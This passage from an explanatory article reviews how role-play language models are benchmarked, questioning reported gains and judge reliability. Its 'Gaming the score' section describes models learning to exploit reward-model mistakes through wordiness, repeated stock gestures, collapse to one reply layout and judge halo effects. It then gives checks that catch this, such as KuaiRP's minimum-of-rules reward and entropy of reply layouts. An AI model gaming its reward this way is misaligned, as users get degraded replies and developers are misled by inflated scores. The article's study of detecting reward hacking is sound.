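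The model started as Qwen3-32B and improved on two benchmarks, both scored from 0 to 100. The last two rows are components of Role-Play Bench, and higher is better for all of them:

| | Qwen3-32B | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSER | 22.9 | 50.9 | 53.1 |
| Role-Play Bench | 50.8 | 58.4 | 65.7 |
| Staying in character | 29.8 | 69.4 | 69.0 |
| Leaving the user something to reply to | 93.1 | 74.8 | 74.4 |

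The abstract of *HER* reports gains of 30.26% on CoSER and 14.97% on Role-Play Bench, but these are differences in points. The CoSER score more than doubled. Nearly all of that gain came from imitation, and reinforcement learning added 2.2 points. On Role-Play Bench, reinforcement learning added 7.3 points, about half of the total gain. The trained model stays in character far more reliably but gives users less to respond to, and the overall score does not show this.

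People checked the judges, but the paper reports no test in which users talked to the finished model. Two experts compared their own preferences with those of the model that labelled the judge's training data. Du and colleagues report 80.5% agreement on 50 held-out pairs, but 80.5% of 50 is not a whole number. Since 161 out of 200 is exactly 80.5%, the figure may include the 150 pairs they used to refine the labelling prompt. The experts agreed with each other 84% of the time. The benchmarks are also not independent of the project. Several of the researchers work at MiniMax, which made Role-Play Bench, and the judge for CoSER was a larger Qwen3 model that may favour the same responses as the project's smaller Qwen3 model.

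The size of a gain also depends on the starting point. In *Thinking in Character*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to reason as the character would, and its CharacterBench average rose from 3.19 to 3.69. But 3.19 was the score of a version they had already fine-tuned on film and television dialogue. Zhou and colleagues had measured the ordinary chat version of Llama-3-8B at 3.60 in Chinese and 3.65 in English, so most of the gain may only have recovered what the model lost in fine-tuning. When *Character-R1* applied the same method to Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose by 0.01 over the untouched model.

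### Gaming the score

A judge's grade reflects both what people value and the judge's own mistakes. Even before any training, CharacterJudge's grades for human-likeness correlate with people's at only 0.52 in Chinese. If both sets of grades are equally spread out, when the judge grades a reply one point higher, people will on average grade it only about half a point higher.

Training makes this worse because it reinforces whatever raises the score, and exploiting a judge's mistake is often easier than making a real improvement. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, saw this in counselling and creative writing. As training went on, the score from their reward model (a judge trained on people's preferences) kept rising, while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Habits that the reward model scored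 highly spread to most replies and even appeared in the trained model's private reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score.

One such habit is wordiness, which Du and colleagues list among the superficial cues that let a model game its reward. Stock phrases are another. If the judge gives higher scores when Dorota wipes the flour off her hands before she speaks, she might do it in every reply after training. This is a nice touch the first time, but CharacterBench would still give each repetition a 5, because its raters and its judge see one new reply at a time.

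MiniMax trains its role-play model on user signals, such as regenerated replies and time spent, and calls loss of diversity the primary risk. It says this kind of training often overfits by the second pass through the data, so the company stops early when diversity drops.

Du and colleagues measured the same thing in the layout of replies, the order in which a character's thoughts, gestures and speech appear. In one run, a single layout made up more than 90% of replies by training step 28 and 96% by step 50. They prevented this by rearranging the imitation data, which reduced one layout's share of it from 75% to 2.5%. In the new run, the most common layout stayed between 43% and 54% of replies for 100 steps.

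Judges can also learn to pick the same reply as better on every criterion, which is an extreme halo effect. This happened when Du and colleagues trained their judge on unbalanced examples. By the end of training, each reply won on at least one criterion in only 6% of the judge's verdicts. With balanced examples, that share stayed around 70%, and the judge was 74% accurate on 800 test pairs, compared with 70% for the judge trained on unbalanced examples.

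### Checks that catch it

The simplest check is to count. *KuaiRP*, a family of role-play models from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, had trouble with replies that grew longer as conversations went on and copied earlier lines word for word. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes three rules, each worth 0 or 1, that together form the reward:

reward = min(format, length, diversity)

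Taking the minimum means that a reply earns 1 only if it passes all three, so a good length can't make up for a repeated line. The length rule allows 1 to 100 characters of speech. The diversity rule splits each sentence into overlapping pairs of letters and compares it with every earlier sentence:

similarity = pairs in both sentences / pairs in either sentence

A reply fails if its similarity to an earlier one is above 0.4. If Dorota says "Mind the ice, kid" one night and "Mind the step, kid" the next, the sentences share 9 of 18 pairs, so their similarity is 0.5 and she gets no points.

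That example also shows the drawback, since a gruff baker ought to have a few favourite sayings. The length rule also ignores text marked as a gesture, so a model could write a long description of Dorota's hands and still pass.

Different measures catch different kinds of sameness. In the run that collapsed to one layout, the share of two-word sequences that were unique was 0.433, slightly better than the 0.426 of the healthy run. A measure of how many four-word sequences one reply shares with the others was about eleven times higher in the collapsed run. The plainest warning came from entropy:

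*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of replies with layout *i*. Four equally common layouts give an *H* of 2, and a single layout gives 0. The collapsed run fell from 1.32 to 0.29.

Repetition is also a useful warning sign in fiction. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that training a small model on rubric grades for its stories raised its repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58, while the paper's own method lowered it to 7.52. The rubric-trained model also inserted stray symbols and foreign text, which a reader would have noticed within a few stories.

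Adding diversity to the reward isn't enough, because a model can earn it with replies that are irrelevant, wordy or only superficially different. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) therefore gives credit for diversity only to replies that pass a quality threshold, and penalises excessive length separately. Baldo and colleagues have a language model read samples during training and write new penalties for any bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. This is more flexible than a fixed list of rules, but it depends on the language model detecting the habit.

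Developers should also keep one measure out of training. If the training score rises while the held-out one falls, as happened in counselling and creative writing, they should stop training. The best held-out measure is probably to have a group of people talk to the character long enough to get bored.

### Questions to ask about a published score

- Who compared the ranking with people's, and how many models did they include? With fewer than about 20, even a high correlation leaves a lot of doubt.
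- Which version of the model did the gain start from, and is the gain in points or in percent?
- Which dimensions went up, and which went down?
- Did the training use the test's own questions, labels or judge?
- Did people talk to the finished model, and were the conversations long enough to show the claimed improvement?
- How long are the replies, and how similar are they across a whole conversation?
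- Does the order stay the same with another judge or other weights?
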